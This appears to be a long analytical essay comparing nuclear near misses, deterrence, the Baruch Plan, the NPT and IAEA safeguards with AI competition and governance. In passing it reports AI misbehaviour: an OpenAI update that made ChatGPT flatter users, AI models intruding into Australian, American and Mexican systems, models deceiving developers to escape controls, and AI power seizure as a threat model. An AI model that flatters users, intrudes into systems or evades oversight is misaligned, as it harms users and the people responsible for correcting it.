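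Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the American alert in reply. Under standard procedure, they should have referred the question to their superiors. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) describes a memorandum from 1989 in which Perroots, who was retiring, asked what might have happened if he had advised otherwise. A presidential advisory board investigated and concluded in 1990 that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) highlights the finding that Perroots had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

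Miles searched the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and found little sign of fear. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance, and the Czechoslovak intelligence report gave it barely more than a page. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, when a disguised attack would have been most likely. When the Politburo met on 15 November, it discussed domestic matters. Miles traces the story of a near war largely to the KGB double agent Oleg Gordievsky, who spoke of an urgent telegram that nobody has found in the archives.

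The Soviet General Staff's papers remain closed, and its journal published a confidential article in February 1984 complaining that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for war. Miles makes the stronger case about Soviet leaders, but his evidence is less relevant to what would have happened if Perroots had raised the alert. The National Security Archive reported in November 2025 that the State Department had deleted 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memorandum, from its official history, which makes that part of the record harder for historians to reach.

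On 25 January 1995 the Russian radar at Olenegorsk picked up a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its radar signature resembled that of an American Trident missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch by letter five weeks earlier, but the letter never reached the radar crew. A day later Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said publicly that the alert had made him turn to the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike, something he had never done before.

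Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Officers at the warning station said they soon saw that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen. Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten and finds it plausible that aides staged the briefcase scene the following day. Yeltsin had reasons to emphasize the danger, since the war in Chechnya was going badly and he wanted the West to remember that Russia was a nuclear power.

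### Luck or safeguards

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that accidents are normal in systems as complex and tightly connected as nuclear command, because failures combine in ways that designers do not foresee. The 1979 alarm was harmless partly because it came at a quiet time. If it had coincided with a real Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have launched bombers. Sagan also found that officials kept their faith in the system by blaming a chip or a careless operator. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* collects cases and similarly concludes that the world has been lucky and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, have "saved the day" on several occasions.

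Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that none came very close to war and that the people in charge were, with rare exceptions, careful and responsible.

Tertrais and Chatham House are partly describing the same facts, since Tertrais treats a careful officer as a safeguard and Chatham House treats one as good luck. Three kinds of evidence could distinguish between their views.

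- Did the person who stopped the escalation follow procedure or break it? If an organisation trains its people to do what saved it, another officer would probably have done the same.
- How many further checks remained? A false alarm with three working checks behind it is much less frightening than one with none.
- Did the checks fail independently? Radars and satellites that use different physics can correct each other, but two sensors that share a fault cannot.

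By these tests, the 1979 and 1995 false alarms support Tertrais. In 1979 officers followed their procedures and several independent sensors contradicted the display, and in 1995 the crew tracked the rocket until its course showed it was not a threat. The B-59 incident supports Sagan. Savitsky could not reach Moscow, and if Ketov is right, the crew survived partly because a man with a lamp was standing in Savitsky's way. Petrov and Perroots both used their judgement where the rules called for a different response, but it is uncertain what would have happened at the next check if they had followed the rules. The Soviet launch procedures and General Staff logs from 1983 would help answer this, but they are still secret.

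Secrecy biases the evidence in both directions. Storytellers have favoured the dramatic versions, as accounts of Yeltsin's briefcase show. But historians can study only the incidents that somebody disclosed, and the two that depended most on one person, B-59 and Petrov's alarm, stayed secret until the 1990s.

### What 77 clean years can rule out

If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. From the first Soviet test in 1949 to 2026, *n* is 77.

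| Yearly risk | Chance of no war in 77 years | Chance of a war in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 0.35% | 76% | 16% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 3% | 10% | 78% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 86% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, zero wars in 77 years rules out only yearly risks above about 3.8%, which would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The record does little to distinguish between risks below that level. Seventy-seven peaceful years are only twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with one of 1%, so someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible should end up favouring the lower one by only two to one. Yet a yearly risk of 1% makes a world war within a lifetime about as likely as not.

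Most published estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war fall in a range where eight decades without one cannot show which is right. The forecaster Nate Silver has put the risk of a large nuclear war at about 0.35% a year. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated only the risk from crises like the one over Cuba, by multiplying four numbers. Events that could start such a crisis had occurred about three times in 50 years, or 6% a year, and one in three had become a full crisis. He gave a 10–50% chance that a full crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and another 10–50% chance that this would grow into an all-out war. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The last two factors are judgements, and they account for most of the gap between his low and high figures.

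In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that a nuclear conflict would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median among forecasters with strong track records was 1%. These are equivalent to roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. The estimates cover only very large wars, so the risk of any nuclear use must be higher.

Assuming a constant risk is also a simplification, because the danger comes in bursts. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016), which warns against exaggerating threats, reports that John F. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at "between one in three and even". If Kennedy was right, those two weeks carried as much risk as 77 years at a steady 0.5–0.9% a year. Stigler suspects he may have greatly overestimated the danger, in which case the crisis carried much less risk.

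Counting incidents instead of years does not help much. All 49 of the episodes that Tertrais examined ended without nuclear use. At the same confidence, that rules out only an average chance of war above about 6% per episode. If each had carried a 2% chance, there would still have been a 37% chance that none led to war. The outcomes alone cannot show that the episodes were far from war, so Tertrais has to rely on the details of each case. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, which is sceptical of nuclear alarm, accepts that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war.

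### Why survivors see a clean record

If 1,000 worlds entered 1949 with two nuclear powers, about 96 would reach 2026 without a nuclear war at a yearly risk of 3%, and about 926 would at 0.1%. If a nuclear war leaves nobody able to write history, every historian in 2026 looks back on decades without one. A historian who inferred from this that the risk was low would be just as confident in the dangerous worlds as in the safe ones. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow".

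Philosophers dispute how much this selection effect matters. In John Leslie's example, a prisoner is still alive after fifty marksmen fire at him. He could not have observed any other result, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, people alive after 77 years without nuclear war have some reason to think the risk was low. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas also rejects the claim that this effect biases estimates drawn from history.

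Survivorship bias is a smaller problem for nuclear war than for human extinction. A single warhead fired at sea, or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, would leave billions of people to record it. Eight decades without nuclear war are therefore sound evidence that small nuclear wars are not frequent, but weaker evidence about a war that could end civilisation. Near misses are least affected by the bias because everybody survives them, which is a reason to study them closely even though each one is disputed.

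### What remains of the hopeful argument

The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that governments can manage a dangerous technology. If the yearly risk of nuclear war was 1%, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years was still roughly even. AI rivals who copied American and Soviet methods might therefore be copying a policy that worked or one that had not failed yet.

Arms control also played a smaller part in the near misses than the strong version of the argument assumes. Chatham House points out that the hotline set up after the Cuban crisis went unused during both the September 1983 alarm and Able Archer. In the cases that ended best, officers had a second source of information and a few minutes to consult it, neither of which came from a treaty.

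The weak version is almost unaffected. Cutting the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5% would raise the chance of 77 years without one from 46% to 68%, a large benefit even though nobody could observe the difference. If luck explains much of the absence of nuclear war, agreements are more urgent, because there is no reason to expect the luck to last.

### AI near misses

Nuclear false alarms were easy to notice, because a warning appeared on screens in several command centres at once and somebody had to act on it or explain it away. A misbehaving AI system may instead appear to be doing well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's tests, and trial users had liked it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, a misgiving similar to Petrov's, but OpenAI overruled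 them because of the test and trial results, as it admitted the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The rest of that episode went better than most nuclear ones. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. It also published an account of the mistake and the checks it would add. All this depended on the model being in public use, where millions of people could see the fault.

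Outsiders cannot observe incidents inside a company. They know about the OpenAI model's intrusion into the Australian statistics service because the company disclosed it. The case closely resembles the NORAD alarm of 1979, since in both a test crossed into a live system that should have been out of its reach. NORAD could check the alarm against independent sensors within a minute, whereas the developers of the models that attacked American and Mexican systems learned of the attacks late.

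Reporting rules may not catch near misses. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but most categories cover only incidents in which death, injury or catastrophe has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. Under a nuclear equivalent of that law, the B-59, NORAD and Petrov incidents would all have gone unreported.

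Even when a government learns of a rival's false alarm, the rival may resent its concern. After the 1979 alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Pentagon and White House officials drafted a reply that called his message inaccurate and unacceptable, and Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the draft's tone was gratuitously insulting. Shulman was more worried that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" in the United States and that officials had grown complacent about them. Seven months after the alarm, NORAD's computers produced another false missile warning.

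## Mutual vulnerability in the Cold War and in an AI race

Many strategists credit the Cold War's long peace mainly to mutual vulnerability rather than to treaties or luck. On their account, arms control protected that vulnerability but did not create it. If they are right, AI rivals could copy the treaties and still lack the mutual vulnerability that made them work.

### Why a second strike makes waiting safe

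A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever weapons survive. The table gives invented payoffs for one side in a crisis, where more negative numbers mean larger losses.

| Outcome for one side | If a first strike disarms the victim | If the victim can still retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side strikes | 0 | 0 |
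| It strikes first | −10 | −100 |
| The rival strikes first | −100 | −100 |

Suppose a government sees a chance *p* that its rival is about to attack, which would mean a loss of 100. Its expected loss from waiting is then 100*p*. If a first strike would disarm the rival, attacking brings a loss of only 10, so the government does better to attack once *p* exceeds 10%. The rival can make the same calculation, and a false alarm could push both into a war that neither wants. If the victim can still retaliate, attacking brings a certain loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is never higher than that, so even a frightened government has no reason to strike first.

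Missile defence could upset this balance even if nobody built another warhead. If a surprise attack destroyed 1,800 of a country's 2,000 warheads, a shield that could stop 300 would stop all 200 survivors, though it would be almost useless against the full force. The side with the shield could therefore strike first and escape retaliation. Under the ABM Treaty's limit of 100 interceptors, at least 100 of the survivors would get through. Both governments agreed to leave most of their own people undefended because that made a surprise attack pointless.

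Vulnerability can also survive without a treaty. After the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon cites Poseidon as a sign that a state worried about its second strike will find another way to deliver its bombs. Still, the treaty preserved vulnerability more cheaply than an arms race would have.

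Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares enough can outbid a strong one. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its bombs make it quite secure against invasion. But raising the risk of war in this way also creates more occasions for accidents, which vulnerability does not prevent.

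### Parity, and a lead that might last

Fear of retaliation gave the United States and the Soviet Union a reason to avoid war, but agreeing on arms limits took more, including rough parity. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its launchers only after it had caught up with the United States. Hatz reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They consider a comparable agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean.

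The United States leads in AI, and China was about six months behind in 2025, according to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A six-month lead would hardly have mattered in a missile race, but it could matter in AI if the leader can turn it into a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. The usual explanation of how this could happen is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation designs a better one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the first state to start one could leave its rivals far behind.

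Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the possibility of a permanent lead removes a basis for arms control. He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs to each other and let monitors check them. If leads are temporary, both sides gain from the warning this gives them about the other's training runs. If a lead could become permanent, the side that is behind would still welcome the warning, but the leader would have no incentive to give it. Some American companies already want to preserve the lead. Ferguson reports that in May 2026 Anthropic urged policymakers to lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months and said that tighter export controls could give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

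A lasting monopoly on advanced AI is far from certain. In an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), a state with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The leader therefore needs a long lead, which rivals can shorten by stealing its model. AI companies generally rate 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level 5 would keep out a determined operation by a well-resourced state. Recursive self-improvement would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI systems, in which case no government would have the advantage.

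Fearon goes further and doubts that even superintelligence would end nuclear vulnerability. An attacker would need either a near-perfect defence or a way to destroy nearly all of a rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The rival can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or, in an extreme case, smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country. If Fearon is right, whoever wins the AI race will still face rivals that can destroy its cities, and the Cold War reason for restraint will still apply.

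This is the best argument that the logic of the Cold War carries over to AI, but it depends on defenders having time to adapt. Fearon acknowledges that a sudden improvement in one side's first-strike capability could set off a dangerous scramble to restore the balance. He wrote in 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Such a flaw doesn't expose a command system with no outside connection, but it is a reason not to assume that well-tested software is safe.

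A government that thinks its rival can disarm it will act on that belief, whether or not it is true. Karl Mueller of the American research organisation RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike is technically impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI may make submarines and missiles easier to locate, and that the mere impression of such an ability could push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert.

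### Would the weaker side bargain?

Ferguson turns the parity argument around. In his view, China needs limits now precisely because it is behind.

History offers only partial support, because the Soviet Union was also behind from 1945 to 1949 and chose to build its own bomb. China's position would differ if it expected never to catch up. A lagging state gains by waiting if it expects to close the gap, but it has reason to sign an agreement that freezes the gap if it expects the gap to widen. However, if the United States also expects its lead to grow, it has less reason to sign. An agreement is more likely if both sides are unsure whether the American lead will last, and Daley likewise thinks monitoring is most plausible under that uncertainty.

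A weaker state also has options other than bargaining. Ferguson fears that Beijing will try to gain control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He thinks it might not need to invade, since it could start by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports. He also says that American leaders now show far less self-restraint than Truman's administration did when only the United States had the bomb. China might therefore doubt that the United States would keep an agreement.

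### A danger both sides could see

Restraint also rested on a danger that nobody disputed. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons did, and Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, name deep fear of nuclear war as a key motive for the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even so, agreement was slow, and the first test ban came only after the Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders.

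In June 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. Since then, AI models have broken into computer systems in several countries, and some of the developers learned of it late. These incidents make a loss of control easier to imagine, but they did not settle, as Hiroshima did for the bomb, whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

Experts still disagree about which danger is the main one. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, notes that less intelligent things have rarely controlled more intelligent ones. Fearon worries most about terrorists making biological weapons and about propaganda that destroys trust, and says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. Afina and Lewis thought talk of extinction distracted people from harms already happening, especially to minorities and people in developing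 countries.

Governments in 2026 have not agreed on a common fear either. In May, President Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary testing because he did not want to hinder the American lead in AI. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. Ferguson quotes Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as saying that if the United States does not win in AI, "then it's game over". Bessent described the "ultimate threat" as somebody using AI to create something ten times worse than Covid.

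China's head of state security, Chen Yixin, has called for research into the potential risks of frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. In these statements, neither Bessent nor Chen mentioned a government losing control of its own AI. Xi Jinping came closer in November, when he said that AI should always stay under human control, but he did not say what that would require. In the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments shared a fear of a nuclear war that would destroy them both. The American officials quoted here seem to fear defeat and terrorism more than an accident in an American laboratory.

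### Harm from use and harm from building

A nuclear warhead does most of its harm when somebody fires it. A badly controlled AI system could harm the country that built it without any decision to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI systems with goals of their own seize power.
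- A person or group uses an obedient system to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting there first.
- Rapid disruptions weaken one institution after another until society collapses.
- People hand over control little by little because competition rewards it.

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, directly addresses only the first of these. Of these, only the preventive war requires a rival state to attack.

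The nuclear precedent is weaker for AI accidents, because deterrence works by influencing decisions. The threat of retaliation can stop a leader from launching missiles, but it cannot stop an accident. A state could refrain from building dangerous AI and still be harmed by a rival's mistake. The nearest nuclear equivalent is fallout from weapons tests, which harmed bystanders without any attack. Governments responded to that harm with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but by then scientists could measure fallout and the public had seen its victims.

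Yet the same difference could make restraint easier, because a race would endanger the racers themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this with payoffs in which only the order of the numbers matters. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last adds a possibility they raise but set aside, that a catastrophe such as human extinction would be worse than domination by a rival.

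| Outcome for one side | The case for racing | Adding the dangers of racing | Adding doubts about a decisive advantage | If a race is worse than losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the case for racing, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Adding the dangers of racing lowers the value of a race from 2 to 1 but doesn't change either side's best choice. Adding doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage does change it, because a side then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy.

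That is true only in the strict sense. With those payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a government with even a slight suspicion of its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that, with these payoffs, racing is the better choice against a rival who races, and they take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that a state that starts racing makes others more likely to race. Restraint in this case depends on reassurance, which verification provides.

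In the last column, a government should hold back even if its rival races, so it would not need a treaty. Nuclear rivals never had such a strong reason for restraint, because building one more warhead did not by itself threaten to destroy the builder. But a government will act on these payoffs only if it believes them, and Bessent's remark fits the first column much better.

A race also makes accidents more likely. If it doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. A test showing that a model is dangerous is also of little use if competition forces its developer to go ahead anyway.

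### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to apply deterrence to AI directly. They expect that no great power would sit still while a rival turned its AI lead into domination. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and the threat would discourage anyone from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja set out what would make it stable:

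- States would tell each other which AI projects they would attack. The main red line is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no human involvement.
- Responses would rise in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, so that nobody began with a missile.
- Governments would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival saw it as a drastic escalation.
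- Inspections and other forms of verification would gradually supplement spying.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction in that a state attacks beforehand to stop a rival's AI project, rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran was the weaker state and had no bomb, so this precedent offers little evidence about what would happen if two nuclear powers sabotaged each other's projects. A state with a secure second strike can safely wait, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds.

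Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think AI lacks four of these. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, the victim can see it coming, the victim knows who launched it, and both sides understand how deterrence works. Wildeford and Delaney think it is uncertain whether AI has the other three, which are that the means to retaliate survive, retaliation succeeds, and the weapons don't escape their owners' control. They also doubt that a state would carry out a threat to attack a rival's data centres. If China attacked an American data centre, it would risk a nuclear response, and its leaders might prefer to risk American domination.

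MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) focuses on whether sabotage could achieve enough. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI developers could restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. A delay is a small penalty compared with the prize of world dominance, so the saboteur would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The plan is also circular, because the threat is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat.

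According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a state with poor information might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM could deter only states that believe in it, and that someone may not get the message, a danger familiar from the Cuban crisis. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the need for large data centres, so attacks on them would only slow progress. However, they do not reject sabotage outright, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war.

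Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that states will want to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone proposes it, so agreed steps and clearer signals can only help. They reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation because a threat to disrupt a project can deter even if nobody can prove who disrupted it. They expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for a rival to intervene. In their view, MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can build something more stable.

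They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But an attack on a power grid is obvious when it happens. MIRI expects AI's help to AI researchers to grow smoothly, so there may be no clear moment when a company crosses from assisted to fully automated research.

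The reply is more convincing as a description of the danger than as a claim that the threat would bring stability. A state that feared permanent domination might well attack, and its rivals would be better off knowing this in advance. But Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still steer a rival towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. Those effects are useful but fall well short of preventing a race.

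MIRI's alternative is to draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. Deterrence would then be a way to enforce something like a compute cap, but this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Other proposals would reduce the gains from attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, over threats of preventive war.

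These resilience strategies and MAIM draw on different parts of Cold War practice. The superpowers protected their missiles so that neither could gain by striking first, and left their cities exposed so that fear of retaliation would deter both. The resilience strategies would protect data centres as the superpowers protected missiles, while MAIM would leave them exposed like cities. If an AI lead can become permanent, a well-protected data centre resembles a missile shield, because it lets its owner escape vulnerability. If the lead can't become permanent, leaving data centres exposed mainly invites unnecessary attacks.

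## Civil nuclear power, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and commercial AI

Mutual vulnerability requires at least two countries with nuclear weapons. In 1946 only the United States had them, and diplomats at the United Nations were discussing a plan under which no country would have them.

### The Baruch Plan

The plan grew out of the U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). Its main drafters, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors alone could not police nuclear work. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, and an inspector cannot see which one its owner intends. The drafters therefore wanted an international body to own the dangerous plants itself. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his envoy, put a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission.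 Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech, which set out these terms:

- An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium and thorium supplies. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives.
- Countries could do safer work, such as running research reactors, under the Authority's licence.
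- Countries that broke the rules would face fixed penalties, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them.
- The controls would come into force in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an adequate system was working.

International ownership would have made inspection simpler. If only the Authority may run an enrichment plant, any other plant that inspectors find is, in Baruch's words, an "unambiguous danger signal". The compute cap in the MIRI draft works the same way, because nobody has to judge the purpose of an oversized training run. Baruch also worried about breakout. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so punishment could not wait for a long debate.

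Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The American plan would have opened Soviet mines and plants to foreign managers while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have made the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

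In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes Soviet documents that show how Moscow handled the talks. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan in October as a way to preserve the American monopoly. A scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, had warned him that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. At the end of the year the commission adopted Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

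Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would keep his too. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini in July 1946, during the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, blame the collapse on causes including Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington.

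The Baruch Plan was the one serious attempt to prevent the nuclear race, and it failed under partly favourable conditions. Only the United States had the weapon, governments owned the whole technology, and everyone remembered Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later, and every agreement the two powers reached after that limited a race already under way. Some scholars still want to apply the idea to AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, revive the American proposal for international control and argue that new technologies may demand solutions of similar scope, although they concede that the proposal has no modern precedent.

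### Atoms for Peace and the bargain of 1968

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, and President Dwight Eisenhower tried another approach. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA. It never held much material, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to sell or give reactors directly, in return for a promise of peaceful use.

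The programme spread knowledge that could also serve a weapons project. In the 1950s Canada helped India build a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in a nuclear explosion in May 1974, which it called peaceful. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed common rules for nuclear sales.

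The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but they promised not to help anyone else acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to civil nuclear technology, and countries able to supply it promised to share it. About 190 states have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

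Scholars have proposed similar bargains for AI. In O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, a group of states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict access to chips for states that did not join. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would let a few states develop advanced AI under agreed norms of use while the rest received a share of the benefits.

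A country can get the benefits of AI without training a frontier model, much as it can run a power station without enriching uranium. Its people can use a foreign model over the internet, but the country then depends on a supplier that can cut it off. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States eventually stopped fuelling an Indian power station that an American company had built. Like the NPT, an AI bargain would start by dividing countries into those that may build frontier models and those that may not. The five nuclear powers' slow progress on disarmament has angered other NPT members for decades, and the leading AI states could cause the same resentment if they did not keep a promise to share AI's benefits.

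### How safeguards work

The IAEA's inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material much as auditors keep accounts of money.

1. **Declaration.** A state lists all its nuclear material, gives the agency the designs of its nuclear plants, and reports every later change in its stocks.
2. **Measurement.** Inspectors count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure the radiation they give off and send samples to the agency's laboratories in Austria.
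3. **Seals and cameras.** Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements around places such as the pools that hold used fuel. If a seal is broken or a camera fails, inspectors have to measure the material again.
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors return regularly and compare what they find with the state's reports. If they suspect an undeclared site, the agency can ask to visit it.

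For each part of a plant, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, so it should hold 110. If inspectors measure 109.5, the gap could be a measurement error, but if they measure 101, nine kilograms are missing, which the agency considers enough for a bomb. The agency sets a quantity of each material whose loss it aims to detect, and it bases the time allowed for detection on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

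| Material | Quantity that could make one bomb | Target time for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Accounting alone is too imprecise for the largest plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Seals and cameras help because they can show that nobody moved the material, even when inspectors cannot weigh it precisely.

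### Iraq's hidden programme and the stronger rules

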